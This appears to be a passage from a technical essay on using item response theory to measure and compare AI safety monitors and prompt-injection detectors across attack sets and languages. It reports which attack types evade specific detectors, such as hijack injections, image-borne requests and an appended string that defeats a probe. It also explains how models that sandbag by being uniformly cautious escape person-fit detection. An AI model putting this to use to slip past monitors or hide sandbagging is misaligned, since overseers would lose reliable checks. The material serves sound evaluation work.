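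Cook and Eignor also warn that equating was meant for small differences in difficulty between versions of one test, and that no method works well when tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. Even when two attack sets measure the same ability, a large gap in difficulty reduces precision. For a monitor of ability 2, the standard error of the score is 0.20 on 100 attacks of difficulty 2 and 0.75 on 100 attacks of difficulty −2. Both scores can be on one scale, but the easy set gives a developer a better chance of getting a score well above the monitor's true ability.

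### Common monitors or common attacks

The simplest design is to run the same panel of monitors on both attack sets. If the software uses that panel to set the scale's zero and unit each time, the two scales already agree, apart from estimation error. Cook and Eignor consider this design impractical for an exam like the SAT, since few candidates would sit two full tests. Fatigue and boredom don't affect monitors, so this design is often the best choice for them.

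Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the design in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* to measure the capabilities of more than 3,000 language models. Fitting a whole benchmark at once was too slow, so they split the questions into subsets of at least 100 and calibrated each separately. Every model had answered every question, so the models linked the subsets.

Another design is to split a pool of monitors at random and give each half a different attack set. This assumes the halves have equal average ability, which is reasonable for thousands of students but not for 30 monitors. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two random halves of 15 typically differ by about 0.37.

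Often the two panels of monitors are different, because some older monitors are no longer available or because two organisations worked separately. The attack sets then need anchors, which are attacks that both panels face. Moses recommends anchors that represent the whole test in content and average difficulty, and repeats a long-standing rule of at least 20 anchors or 20% of the test. Under the stricter reading of that rule, a set of 200 attacks would need 40 anchors.

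Anchors link two scales less precisely when the panels of monitors are small. With 25 monitors in each panel, the standard error of one anchor's difficulty under the Rasch model is at least 0.4 logits in each calibration. The average shift then has a standard error of at least 0.13 logits with 20 anchors and at least 0.25 with five. This error moves every converted score in the same direction, and adding non-anchor attacks does not reduce it.

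### Finding the conversion

The mean-sigma method chooses $A$ and $B$ so that the anchors have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales. Take three anchors:

| | Difficulty on scale X | Difficulty on scale Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Anchor 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Anchor 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The ratio of the standard deviations gives $A = 2$, and the means give $B = 0 - 2\times(-0.5) = 1$. The conversion is therefore

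$$\theta_X = 2\,\theta_Y + 1,$$

and the score of 0.6 on Y becomes 2.2 on X. Difficulties convert in the same way, while discriminations are halved. For example, an attack with difficulty 0.1 and discrimination 1.6 on Y has difficulty 1.2 and discrimination 0.8 on X. The monitor's chance of catching it is 69% on either scale.

Under the Rasch model, the analyst would only add the difference between the means, 0.5, so the score of 0.6 would become 1.1. But the anchors are twice as far apart on X as on Y, which should not happen if the Rasch model fits both sets. This would be a reason to reject the model if the difficulties were exact, but with three noisy estimates it could easily be chance.

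*IRT Equating using mirt* (Briggs) shows a weakness of mean-sigma with simulated data. Two groups of 500 test takers each took their own 20-question test, and the two tests shared ten questions. The second group had an average ability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the first group's scale, so a perfect method would recover those numbers.

| | Average ability of second group | Standard deviation |
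|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| No conversion | 0 | 1 |
| Mean-mean | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mean-sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Fixed anchors | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Mean-sigma estimated the spread least accurately because a few anchors were very easy. The easiest had an estimated difficulty of −0.92 in the first group and −3.34 in the second, while the true conversion would have given about −1.8. An able group's answers to an easy question provide little information, so such difficulty estimates are very uncertain, and a couple of extreme ones can dominate a standard deviation. Mean-mean avoids this by calculating $A$ from the average discriminations, though discriminations are usually harder to estimate than difficulties.

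The Stocking-Lord method compares curves instead. At each ability, one can add up the chances of catching each anchor to get the expected number of anchors caught. Each calibration gives its own curve of this total, and the method looks for the $A$ and $B$ that bring the two curves closest together:

$$\min_{A,B} \sum_k \Big[ \sum_{j} P(\theta_k;\, a_{jX},\, b_{jX}) - \sum_{j} P(\theta_k;\, a_{jY}/A,\, A b_{jY}+B) \Big]^2 .$$

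Here $j$ runs over the anchors and $k$ over a grid of abilities, from −4 to 4 in Briggs's example. An anchor with an extremely low difficulty distorts the result very little, because almost every monitor on the grid catches it whether its difficulty is −3 or −5. The related Haebara method compares the curves one anchor at a time rather than their totals.

The analyst can also avoid a separate conversion in two ways. One is to keep the anchors' parameters from the first calibration fixed in the second and estimate everything else, including the new panel's average and spread. This treats the estimates from the first panel as exact, which is risky if that panel had only 20 monitors. The other is to fit all the data together, which uses both panels to estimate each anchor and treats attacks that a panel never faced as missing data. This requires a separate ability distribution for each panel,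 because a shared one would wrongly imply that the panels are equally able.

One simulated data set isn't enough to determine which method is best, but Briggs notes that curve methods are well documented to be more stable. For small panels of monitors, Stocking-Lord or a joint fit seems safer than mean-sigma, whose main advantage is that it can be calculated by hand.

Once the scales agree, the analyst can convert each monitor's ability into a detection rate on a common reference set. Suppose the set has equal numbers of attacks with difficulties 1, 2 and 3, all with discrimination 1. The monitor with ability 2.2 on X would catch 54% of them on average. A buyer may find this rate easier to use than an ability, and it can be compared across monitors even if none of them faced the reference set.

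### What happens when developers train on the anchors

Anchors work only if their difficulty stays the same for both panels. That can change if an organisation publishes its anchors and the developers of newer monitors train on them. Developers can do this legitimately, since the anchors are real attacks that a monitor should catch. But the newer monitors may then recognise these particular attacks without becoming better at catching others.

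Take the Rasch model, and let the old and new panels have the same true average ability, 0. The anchors' average difficulty is also 0, but training has made them one logit easier for the newer monitors alone. Calibrating on the new panel then gives the anchors an average difficulty of −1. Equating takes the difference as a difference between the scales:

$$B = 0 - (-1) = 1.$$

The ability estimate for every newer monitor and the difficulty estimate for every new attack are one logit too high. These errors cancel, so the model still predicts the newer monitors' results on the new attacks correctly, and the fit looks normal. The predictions are wrong for older attacks that were never published. The equated scores give an average newer monitor a 73% chance of catching such an attack with difficulty 0, when the true chance is 50%.

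A leak that affects only some anchors can distort scores less than one that affects all of them, or more. If five of 20 anchors become a logit easier for the newer monitors, matching the means inflates those monitors' scores by a quarter of a logit. Mean-sigma can also change the spread of the scores. Suppose the true difficulties are −1, 0 and 1 for both panels, and the hardest anchor falls to 0 for the newer panel. Mean-sigma then gives $A = 1.73$ and $B = 0.58$, and a newer monitor with a true ability of 2 gets a score of 4.04.

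### Detecting anchors that have shifted

In psychometrics, a question shows differential item functioning when test takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Psychometricians call this item parameter drift when the groups are earlier and later test takers. An attack shows drift if newer monitors catch it more often than older monitors of the same ability. A higher catch rate among newer monitors is not enough to show drift, because those monitors may be better overall.

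One check is to equate the scales and look for anchors that lie far from the line. The standard Lord's chi-square test compares an attack's difficulty and discrimination in the two groups, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Other tests, such as Mantel-Haenszel, don't need a fitted IRT model. Mantel-Haenszel sorts test takers by total score and compares the groups within each score band, but with a panel of 25 monitors, most bands would be nearly empty.

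Shifted anchors also distort the line used to find them, so analysts usually remove them in rounds. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe such a procedure for Duolingo's English test in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. They fit a provisional mean-sigma line, remove the 10% of anchors farthest from it, and refit, for at most five rounds. They then apply a version of the Haebara method that limits the influence of remaining outliers. The anchors only need to be stable as a group, since upward and downward shifts can cancel.

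Using a robust method to remove outlier anchors fails if most of the anchors have shifted together. Suppose 12 of 20 anchors have leaked and become one logit easier for the newer monitors. A robust method will fit the line to those 12, and the eight unchanged anchors will appear to have become one logit harder. Removing the outliers then removes the unchanged anchors, and the remaining 12 all give the same wrong conversion.

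Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, measured this kind of failure in a simulation based on their language model data. They made some prompts harder or easier in other languages than in English, typically by 0.46 logits, then used Lord's chi-square to pick the 40 prompts that appeared most stable as anchors. The table shows the share of these anchors that had actually shifted, averaged over 300 runs.

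| Share of prompts with a shift | Bad anchors, shifts in both directions | Bad anchors, all prompts shifted to harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

The method did worse than choosing at random when half the prompts were shifted in the same direction. Training on published anchors would make them all easier, which is also a shift in one direction, so the last column is the relevant one. Applying results from translated prompts to leaked attacks is an inference, but the statistical problem is the same.

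### Secret anchors and replacement attacks

Statistical checks can't detect a leak that affects every anchor equally, so testers need some attacks that developers haven't seen. They can keep a second group of anchors secret and use it to equate the scales. If the published anchors are then a logit easier for newer monitors than for older ones, the newer monitors have probably learned those anchors. The secret anchors can leak too, because testing a monitor through a company's online service sends them to that company, which may store them and later train on them.

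Exams face a similar problem with questions that candidates have seen before. Moses traces alternate test forms back to the Army Alpha, a First World War intelligence test whose makers wrote several versions partly to prevent cheating. Candidates shouldn't be able to tell which questions are anchors. The same precaution seems sensible for monitors, because a developer who knows which attacks link the scales could concentrate training on them.

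Testers can put new attacks on the old scale, without using any old anchor, by running a panel of older monitors on them. This works because a monitor whose software and settings are frozen has the same ability as before, whereas a person who retakes an exam a year later may have learned something. Testers can then use the new attacks to check whether a newer monitor was trained on published ones. If the new attacks put its ability at 0, it should catch about 20 of 40 published attacks of difficulty 0. Catching 29 would be nearly three standard errors above that, which is hard to explain by chance.

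Frozen monitors help only as long as they catch some of the new attacks. Old calibrations may also be less accurate for newer systems. When Li and colleagues calibrated questions on language models released before May 2024 and tested later models, the average error of a short adaptive test rose from about 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16. They measured that error against the full question bank, so it would not reveal a shift that affected the short test and the full bank alike.

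Testers eventually have to replace the attacks, and each replacement set needs a new link to the old scale. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.13, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.39. Errors from leaks are worse because they tend to go in the same direction. If leaks inflate the ability estimate by a tenth of a logit at each link, the estimate is half a logit too high after five links.

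Linking every period directly to one reference period avoids the long chain, if enough anchors remain. Jewsbury and colleagues did this with four quarters of Duolingo data, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test takers. They calibrated the quarters separately and combined the results, carrying the uncertainty in each link into the final estimates. The resulting question difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. Panels of monitors are all much smaller, so their links would be far less certain, but the procedure would show how uncertain they are.

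### One safety test in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues used anchors in AI safety, though they tested how well language models resist harmful requests rather than how well monitors detect them. The prompts came from MultiJail, a collection of 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models from five families, including GPT, Claude and Grok, with up to four settings for output randomness. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which gave about 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each was safe.

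All the configurations answered all the prompts, so it might seem that no anchors were needed. But a model can be less safe in Swahili than in English, and a translated prompt can be harder or easier than the original. Neither the test takers nor the questions are sure to stay the same across languages. The researchers first checked that one underlying ability explained most of the variation, and then fitted this model:

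$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model. Configuration $j$ has a general robustness $\theta_j$ and an adjustment $\delta_{jL}$ for language $L$. Prompt $i$ has discrimination $\alpha_i$ and hardness $\beta_i$, and all prompts in a language share the difficulty $\gamma_L$. The last term, $\tau_{iL}$, is the prompt's own gap in that language, called differential item functioning. For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

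Without anchors the model could not separate the last two terms, because adding 1 to Swahili's $\gamma$ and subtracting 1 from the $\tau$ of every Swahili prompt changes no prediction. The standard procedure of discarding shifted prompts in rounds left no anchors, because hardly any useful prompt was stable in all ten languages. Zhang and colleagues instead chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose behaviour differed least between English and the other languages, and used a strong prior to keep their gaps near zero.

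The 40 anchors are better than the alternatives but not perfect. A separate test based on logistic regression flagged the average anchor in three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the average candidate not chosen. Even with anchors, the data can't show whether Swahili prompts are harder or all the models are less safe in Swahili, because adding 1 to Swahili's $\gamma$ and to every configuration's $\delta$ for Swahili again changes nothing. The answer therefore depends on the model's priors.

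Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Refusals caused by misunderstanding the Bengali questions explain little of this difference, because an audit of Grok's responses found that correcting for them changed the rates by less than a percentage point. Configurations of the same model are nearly copies of each other, so the count of 22 overstates the evidence. With one configuration per model, six of 16 failed most often in English.

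This finding depends little on the anchors, since the same 22 appear in the raw rates. Changing the reference language in the model gave between 19 and 22 such configurations. On XSafety, a second multilingual collection, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, but some of them were different, with more from GPT and fewer from Grok.

The gaps for particular prompts do depend on the anchors, and some of the largest came from faults in the test. The largest was for a request about stealing a car, which the Bengali translation turned into a question about warming the car up. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, but bad translations were unusually common among the most extreme ones. Native speakers also examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. A detection rate for Bengali attacks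 would mix such faults with real weaknesses in the monitor, so the same analysis should be useful for monitors too.

The study's general robustness score, $\theta_j$, measures a configuration's robustness in English, because $\delta$ is zero in English. Zhang and colleagues report that 43% of the configurations moved by ten or more places when ranked by $\theta$ instead of by their overall attack success rate. The two kinds of ranking agreed closely within each language, so most of the movement probably comes from comparing English with an average over ten languages, not from adjusting for difficulty.

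The fitted model also predicted results in languages left out of the fit. It rated a randomly chosen safe response as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time, while baselines that relied on success rates in the missing language did no better than chance. When a whole family of models was left out instead, a simple table of each prompt's success rate in each language did slightly better than the fitted model, at 86.3% against 83.4%.

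### Do difficulty and discrimination survive translation?

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this on capability questions, without attacks or monitors. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 open language models, and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 models. They calibrated each language separately and compared the order of the questions with an agreement measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

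Agreement on difficulty was moderate, at 0.54 for the mathematics problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the general-knowledge subjects. Agreement on discrimination was much lower, at 0.19 for mathematics and between 0.13 and 0.32 for general knowledge. Ordinary estimation error is probably not the main cause of the low agreement, because when the models were split into two halves, the estimates from each half agreed strongly within a language. Someone who translates a calibrated attack set should therefore be wary of reusing its discrimination values. The Rasch model, which doesn't need them, looks like the safer choice here as well.

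Even the difficulty of individual questions often changed between languages. For each language, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of the questions with the most stable ranks as anchors to equate its scale to the English one. Of the remaining questions, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions had shifted significantly. The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in general knowledge, both larger than the effect of the leak in the earlier example. In Swahili, 63% of the mathematics problems and 69% of the general-knowledge questions had shifted.

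A translated attack is therefore a poor anchor until someone has tested it. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing questions whose difficulty shifts. Removing attacks from a monitor's test needs more care, because an attack may become harder in Swahili through a bad translation or because monitors really are worse at catching it in that language. The statistics look the same in both cases, and only someone who reads Swahili can tell them apart.

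## Is one ability number enough for a monitor?

If a single ability number is enough to describe each monitor, then a monitor T with higher ability than monitor U should be at least as likely as U to catch each attack, whatever kind it is. This also holds in the two-parameter model, as long as every discrimination is positive. U may still catch some attacks that T misses, since outcomes are partly random, but U should not do reliably better on a whole kind of attack. GPT-5.4 and PIGuard don't fit this description, because their order reverses between the two jailbreak collections in BELLS-O. If many pairs of monitors behave like that, a single number will mislead buyers however carefully testers adjust it for difficulty.

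### Testing for a second ability

The simplest test is to compare predicted and actual catches for each kind of attack separately. Suppose a one-ability model predicts that a monitor will catch 60 of 100 jailbreaks and 60 of 100 prompt injections, and the monitor actually catches 85 and 35. The predicted total of 120 is correct because the model was fitted to match the total, but the prediction for each kind is off by 25, or about five standard errors. No single ability value would make both results likely.

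Unlike that test, checking residual correlations doesn't require anyone to guess the relevant kinds in advance. A residual is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the model's predicted probability of a 1. If one ability explains everything, the residuals on two attacks should be unrelated across monitors. If the monitors that do better than predicted on one attack also do better than predicted on another, the two attacks have something in common besides that ability. Psychometricians call this correlation Yen's $Q_3$ and often treat values above 0.2 as a warning. Two rewordings of the same attack would also give a high value, so somebody has to read the attacks before concluding that there is a second ability.

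Factor analysis starts from the correlations between scores. A factor is a hidden quantity that would make several scores rise and fall together, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation between test takers it accounts for. If the first eigenvalue is many times the second, one number captures most of the differences. Analysts can also keep only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data.

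### A model with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each monitor more than one ability. With two, the chance of a catch is

$$P(\text{catch}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + g))}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the monitor's abilities, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the attack's discriminations on those abilities, and $g$ is higher for easier attacks. With only one ability and $g = -ab$, this reduces to the two-parameter model.

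Suppose jailbreaks depend only on the first ability ($a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0$), injections depend only on the second ($a_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 1$), and $g = 0$ for both.

| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Jailbreaks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor T | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Monitor U | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 82% |

T has the higher detection rate if jailbreaks make up more than about 55% of the attack set, and otherwise U does. A Rasch model fitted to the same results would rank the monitors the same way, because it estimates ability from the number of attacks each monitor catches. Adjusting for difficulty therefore doesn't remove the effect of the attack mix when monitors differ in more than one ability.

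The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other. On an attack with $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$, T and U both have a 73% chance. Real monitors can't always compensate this way. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a text-only classifier blocked all of 100 harmful requests sent as text and none of them when they were sent as images. A second text-only classifier blocked 81 as text and none as images, while a guard that can read images blocked 99 in each form. The images never reach the text-only classifiers, so being better with text could not have helped them.

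### How many abilities do safety benchmarks measure?

The largest studies that test for this used language models that refuse harmful requests rather than separate monitors, and their results conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used five benchmarks of harmful requests and one each on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful), harm in health questions, and truthfulness. They estimated one ability per benchmark for each of the 134 models with complete results, then ran a factor analysis on those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69%, and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm.

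Zhang and colleagues found a dominant factor in MultiJail, where the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. They had decided to use a single model only if this ratio was above 3. On XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. On MultiJail, the average residual correlation was 0.027 for prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories, both far below 0.2.

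| | Eight-benchmark study | MultiJail and XSafety study |
|---|---|---|
| Test takers in the factor analysis | 134 models | 61 configurations of 16 models on MultiJail, 53 configurations on XSafety |
| Content | Harmful requests, over-refusal, health, truthfulness | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| What the analysis correlates | One ability per benchmark | Results on single prompts |
| Responses per prompt | One | Ten on MultiJail, one on XSafety |
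| Result | At least two factors, probably three | One on MultiJail, unclear on XSafety |

The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the disagreement. A test of only harmful requests can't reveal a factor for answering harmless ones. In the eight-benchmark study, ability on the over-refusal benchmark correlated at −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on two of the harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model that refuses more readily does better on those two and worse on the over-refusal one, much as a monitor that flags more readily misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated with each other at 0.89, which agrees with the MultiJail result. If testers first set all monitors to the same false-alarm rate, much of this factor should disappear, though nobody has checked that on monitors.

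This can't be the whole explanation, because two other benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, belonged to other factors. AdvBench and the health benchmark define the contextual-harm factor, but some of what they share could come from how they are scored, since they are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching strings of text. The third factor is the least certain, since some criteria favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the existence of at least two as firmly established.

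Single responses are noisy, and noise can hide a common factor. When Zhang and colleagues simulated models with a single underlying ability, the first component accounted for only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, compared with 73% with ten. XSafety's lower ratio may therefore be partly due to noise. But noise is a poor explanation for the several factors in the eight-benchmark study, because each ability score summarised at least 200 prompts and a separate analysis of single prompts also rejected a one-dimensional model.

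MultiJail's dominant factor might also partly reflect the choice of models. One Grok configuration gave unsafe responses 28.1% of the time, while no configuration from another family exceeded 11.8%. A large gap between one family and the rest can produce a strong first factor by itself.

Newer evidence comes from a single benchmark of harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models with one or more abilities to 81 language models' results on 398 HarmBench prompts, then compared how well they predicted held-out results. The best one-ability model had an error of 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. The copyright ability correlated less with the other two (0.45 and 0.60) than they did with each other (0.79).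 Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorised it. Without the copyright prompts, adding a second ability reduced the error only from 0.293 to 0.278.

When a single score leaves out an ability, the omission can look like bias in particular prompts. Stewart and colleagues first matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on one overall score, and their main test found 13 prompts on which equally able models from the two developers still differed. When they matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of prompt, the same test found one. They caution that separate matching can also hide real differences between developers. Similarly, an anchor attack that seems to have shifted between two panels may have stayed the same but depend on a different ability.

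The number of factors also depends on how varied the tests are. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, applied multidimensional IRT to 100 models' results on ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. The differences between kinds of safety looked minor compared with the difference between safety questions and mathematics or science questions. Ai2 notes that another mix of benchmarks could reveal other dimensions. The plain average score was slightly better than the multidimensional model at ranking models by their results on held-out questions.

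A single ability number seems to summarize a language model's resistance to plain harmful requests tolerably well, but not its safety in general. Monitors may well need more than one number, because many are small classifiers built to detect one thing.

### Monitors that trade places

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts and kept it unchanged across attack types. The jailbreaks were standalone prompts, while the indirect injections were instructions planted in documents. Some injections inserted scams or misinformation. Others, called hijacks, changed how a model responded without adding harmful content. The table gives each detector's miss rate, followed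 by the area under its ROC curve.

| Detector | Jailbreaks | Harmful injections | Hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14%, 0.986 | 65%, 0.444 | 69%, 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 1%, 0.993 | 22%, 0.894 | 69%, 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 8%, 0.955 | 90%, 0.694 | 97%, 0.585 |

All three detectors did much worse on hijacks than on jailbreaks, but hijacks could just be harder attacks on the same ability scale. The better evidence for a second ability number is that, measured by area under the curve, ProtectAI-v2 beats the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 on jailbreaks but is clearly worse on harmful injections. Its area on harmful injections is below 0.5, which means it tended to give documents containing an attack lower scores than clean ones.

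The miss rates also cross, but in the opposite direction. ProtectAI-v2 missed more jailbreaks and fewer injections than the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 because the frozen thresholds no longer gave equal false-alarm rates. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak test and 40% of the harmless documents, while the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 20% and 3%. Someone using detection rates alone would therefore have inferred a second ability but been wrong about which detector was better at catching each type of attack.

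Alotaibi and Ahmed report a larger reversal. They compared a filter that blocks improbable-looking text with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model under attack. The probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, and the filter blocked none. When the same odd string of text was added to each of these requests, the probe blocked 22% and the filter blocked all of them. Because all 100 requests used the same string, these results amount to little more than one attack. The probe's weakness also depended on the model it read. A version trained for a second model blocked 93% of the requests with the string, while the filter still blocked none of the plain ones.

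An experiment by Biswas suggests that the second ability, for injection detectors, might be noticing an instruction where none belongs. All three detectors gave harmlessly worded instructions planted in documents average scores of 0.07 or less, on a scale where 1 means certainly an attack. Prompt-Guard-2 seemed to respond mainly to harmful wording, which these instructions lack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test, in which the 86M version of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged all three explicit jailbreak strings but none of 19 bundles of files used to attack agents. The test cut each bundle off at 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so some of the attacks may not have reached the detector.

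Biswas also found that when the detectors missed an attack, they gave an average probability of at least 99% that the input was harmless. Much of this follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, so an attack had to score very low to count as a miss. The average score over all the hijacks, caught or missed, is a fairer measure. It was 0.15 for ProtectAI-v2 and at most 0.005 for the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2. These detectors rated most hijacks as harmless, so a developer who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch them.

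A high miss rate can instead come from a badly set threshold. Biswas also prompted a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as a detector. It missed 80.5% of hijacks, but its area under the curve was 0.909, so it usually ranked hijacks above harmless documents. Resetting the threshold would help that monitor a great deal and the other three much less.

The detectors also were not better at catching the more dangerous injections. When Biswas ran the injections against two small open models, the ones that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had missed succeeded about as often as the ones they had caught. This is direct evidence that an attack's difficulty for a monitor can be unrelated to its strength against a model.

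Given results like these, testers should estimate a separate ability for each broad kind of attack, at least until they have checked that one is enough. It seems better to fix the kinds in advance than to search for factors in the results of 20 or 30 monitors. Even with data from 81 models, Stewart and colleagues' fixed three-way split predicted better than any unrestricted statistical model with two to ten abilities. Splitting a test makes each estimate less precise. If a monitor catches half of 200 equally difficult attacks, its ability has a standard error of 0.14 logits. If those attacks are split into five kinds of 40 and the monitor catches half of each, the standard error for each kind is 0.32 logits.

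### Missing easy attacks and catching hard ones

A multidimensional model describes differences across a whole panel. Person-fit statistics look for a single test taker whose results make little sense given its estimated ability. The best-known, $l_z$, starts from $l$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the monitor's full pattern of catches and misses. It then compares $l$ with its expected value $E(l)$ and standard deviation $SD(l)$ at the monitor's estimated ability:

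$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{SD(l)}.$$

A strongly negative value means that the pattern is improbable. Take three monitors that each catch 10 of 20 attacks, of which ten have difficulty −2 and ten have difficulty 2:

| Easy attacks caught | Hard attacks caught | Ability (Rasch) | $l_z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5.3 |

All three monitors get the same ability number, but it describes only the first one well. The third catches attacks equally often whether they were easy or hard for the panel.

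Analysts once assumed that $l_z$ followed a standard normal distribution. In 2001, as *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) recounts, the statistician Snijders proved that it does not when ability is itself estimated, as it nearly always is. Analysts can either correct the formula or set the cutoff using data from real test takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did the latter, choosing the value that flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. Their cutoff was −0.87, while a standard normal distribution would have given −1.28.

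They used $l_z$ to look for sandbagging, which here meant that a model behaved more safely than usual because it knew it was being tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. Across three wordings of the instruction, with about ten runs per condition, $l_z$ flagged 80–100% of the runs with selective caution. When the models were cautious on every prompt, it flagged only 18–20% of runs for two of the wordings and 70% for the third. Uniform caution raises the whole profile, so the model looks like an ordinary one with higher ability, typically 1.69 logits higher. Comparing ability with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. By the same logic, $l_z$ would probably not detect that a developer had lowered a monitor's threshold for a test, but the monitor's results on harmless cases would reveal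 it.

A monitor's bad $l_z$ can have several causes, and the attacks behind it help to distinguish them. If the easy attacks it missed are mostly of one kind, the monitor probably lacks an ability that the rest of the panel has. If the hard attacks it caught come from a published collection, it may have trained on them. Unexpected results spread across all kinds of attack suggest that it flags partly at random. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found such patterns mainly in weak language models on medical exams. Most weak models that answered three or more very hard questions correctly fell below the cutoff, and those answers were probably due more to luck than to knowledge.

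A monitor may also get a bad $l_z$ because the panel is unusual. For example, a general language model could get one just because the attacks were calibrated on specialised classifiers.

### When attacks rarely succeed

Every test for a second ability relies on attacks the monitor missed, and a strong monitor misses few. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem when measuring whether pairs of safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. They used a correlation that is 1 if two safeguards fail on exactly the same requests and about 0 if their failures are unrelated. For comparison, they ran the same automated attack three times against the model with no safeguard, which gave three pairs of runs. Any agreement within those pairs came from the attack and the requests.

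On Vicuna, a weakly protected model, the attack succeeded on about 74 of 100 requests, and the runs without a safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard classifier, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the average without safeguards, less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind that average. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that any pair shared a weakness beyond what the attack and the requests produced anyway.

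On Llama 2, which refuses far more often, the attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 requests. The three correlations without a safeguard were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which vary too much to support any comparison. After two runs, the researchers had only the 0.504. No pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna until the third run produced the two lower values.

The guard classifier was an even more extreme case, letting through about 1% of attacks on Llama 2. The correlations between its runs were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. If two runs each have one success in 100 requests, their correlation is 1 if the same request succeeded in both and −0.01 otherwise, so figures like these depend on one or two requests.

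Looking for attacks that the guard misses changes what the test measures. On Vicuna, the first attack succeeded 3% of the time against the guard and 65–75% of the time against each of the other safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a second attack, in which a language model wrote the prompts, with about a thirtieth as many tries. It succeeded 7–24% of the time against the other safeguards and 19% of the time against the guard, nearly as often as with no safeguard (22%). A one-ability model could still fit the monitors' results if the first attack had a high discrimination and the second a low one. But a tester who had used only the first attack would have credited the guard with a large lead that almost disappeared under the second.

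## How can one tell that a monitor is strong only on easy attacks?

A monitor that catches 95% of the attacks in a test may still be poor at catching hard ones. It may have been tested on easier attacks than other monitors were. The test may have been so easy that every decent monitor scored near 100% (a ceiling effect). Or the monitor's detection rate may fall unusually fast as attacks get harder. Adjusting for difficulty corrects for an easier test if the statistical model fits, but it can't recover information lost to a ceiling effect or reveal a fast fall in a monitor that was never tested on hard attacks.

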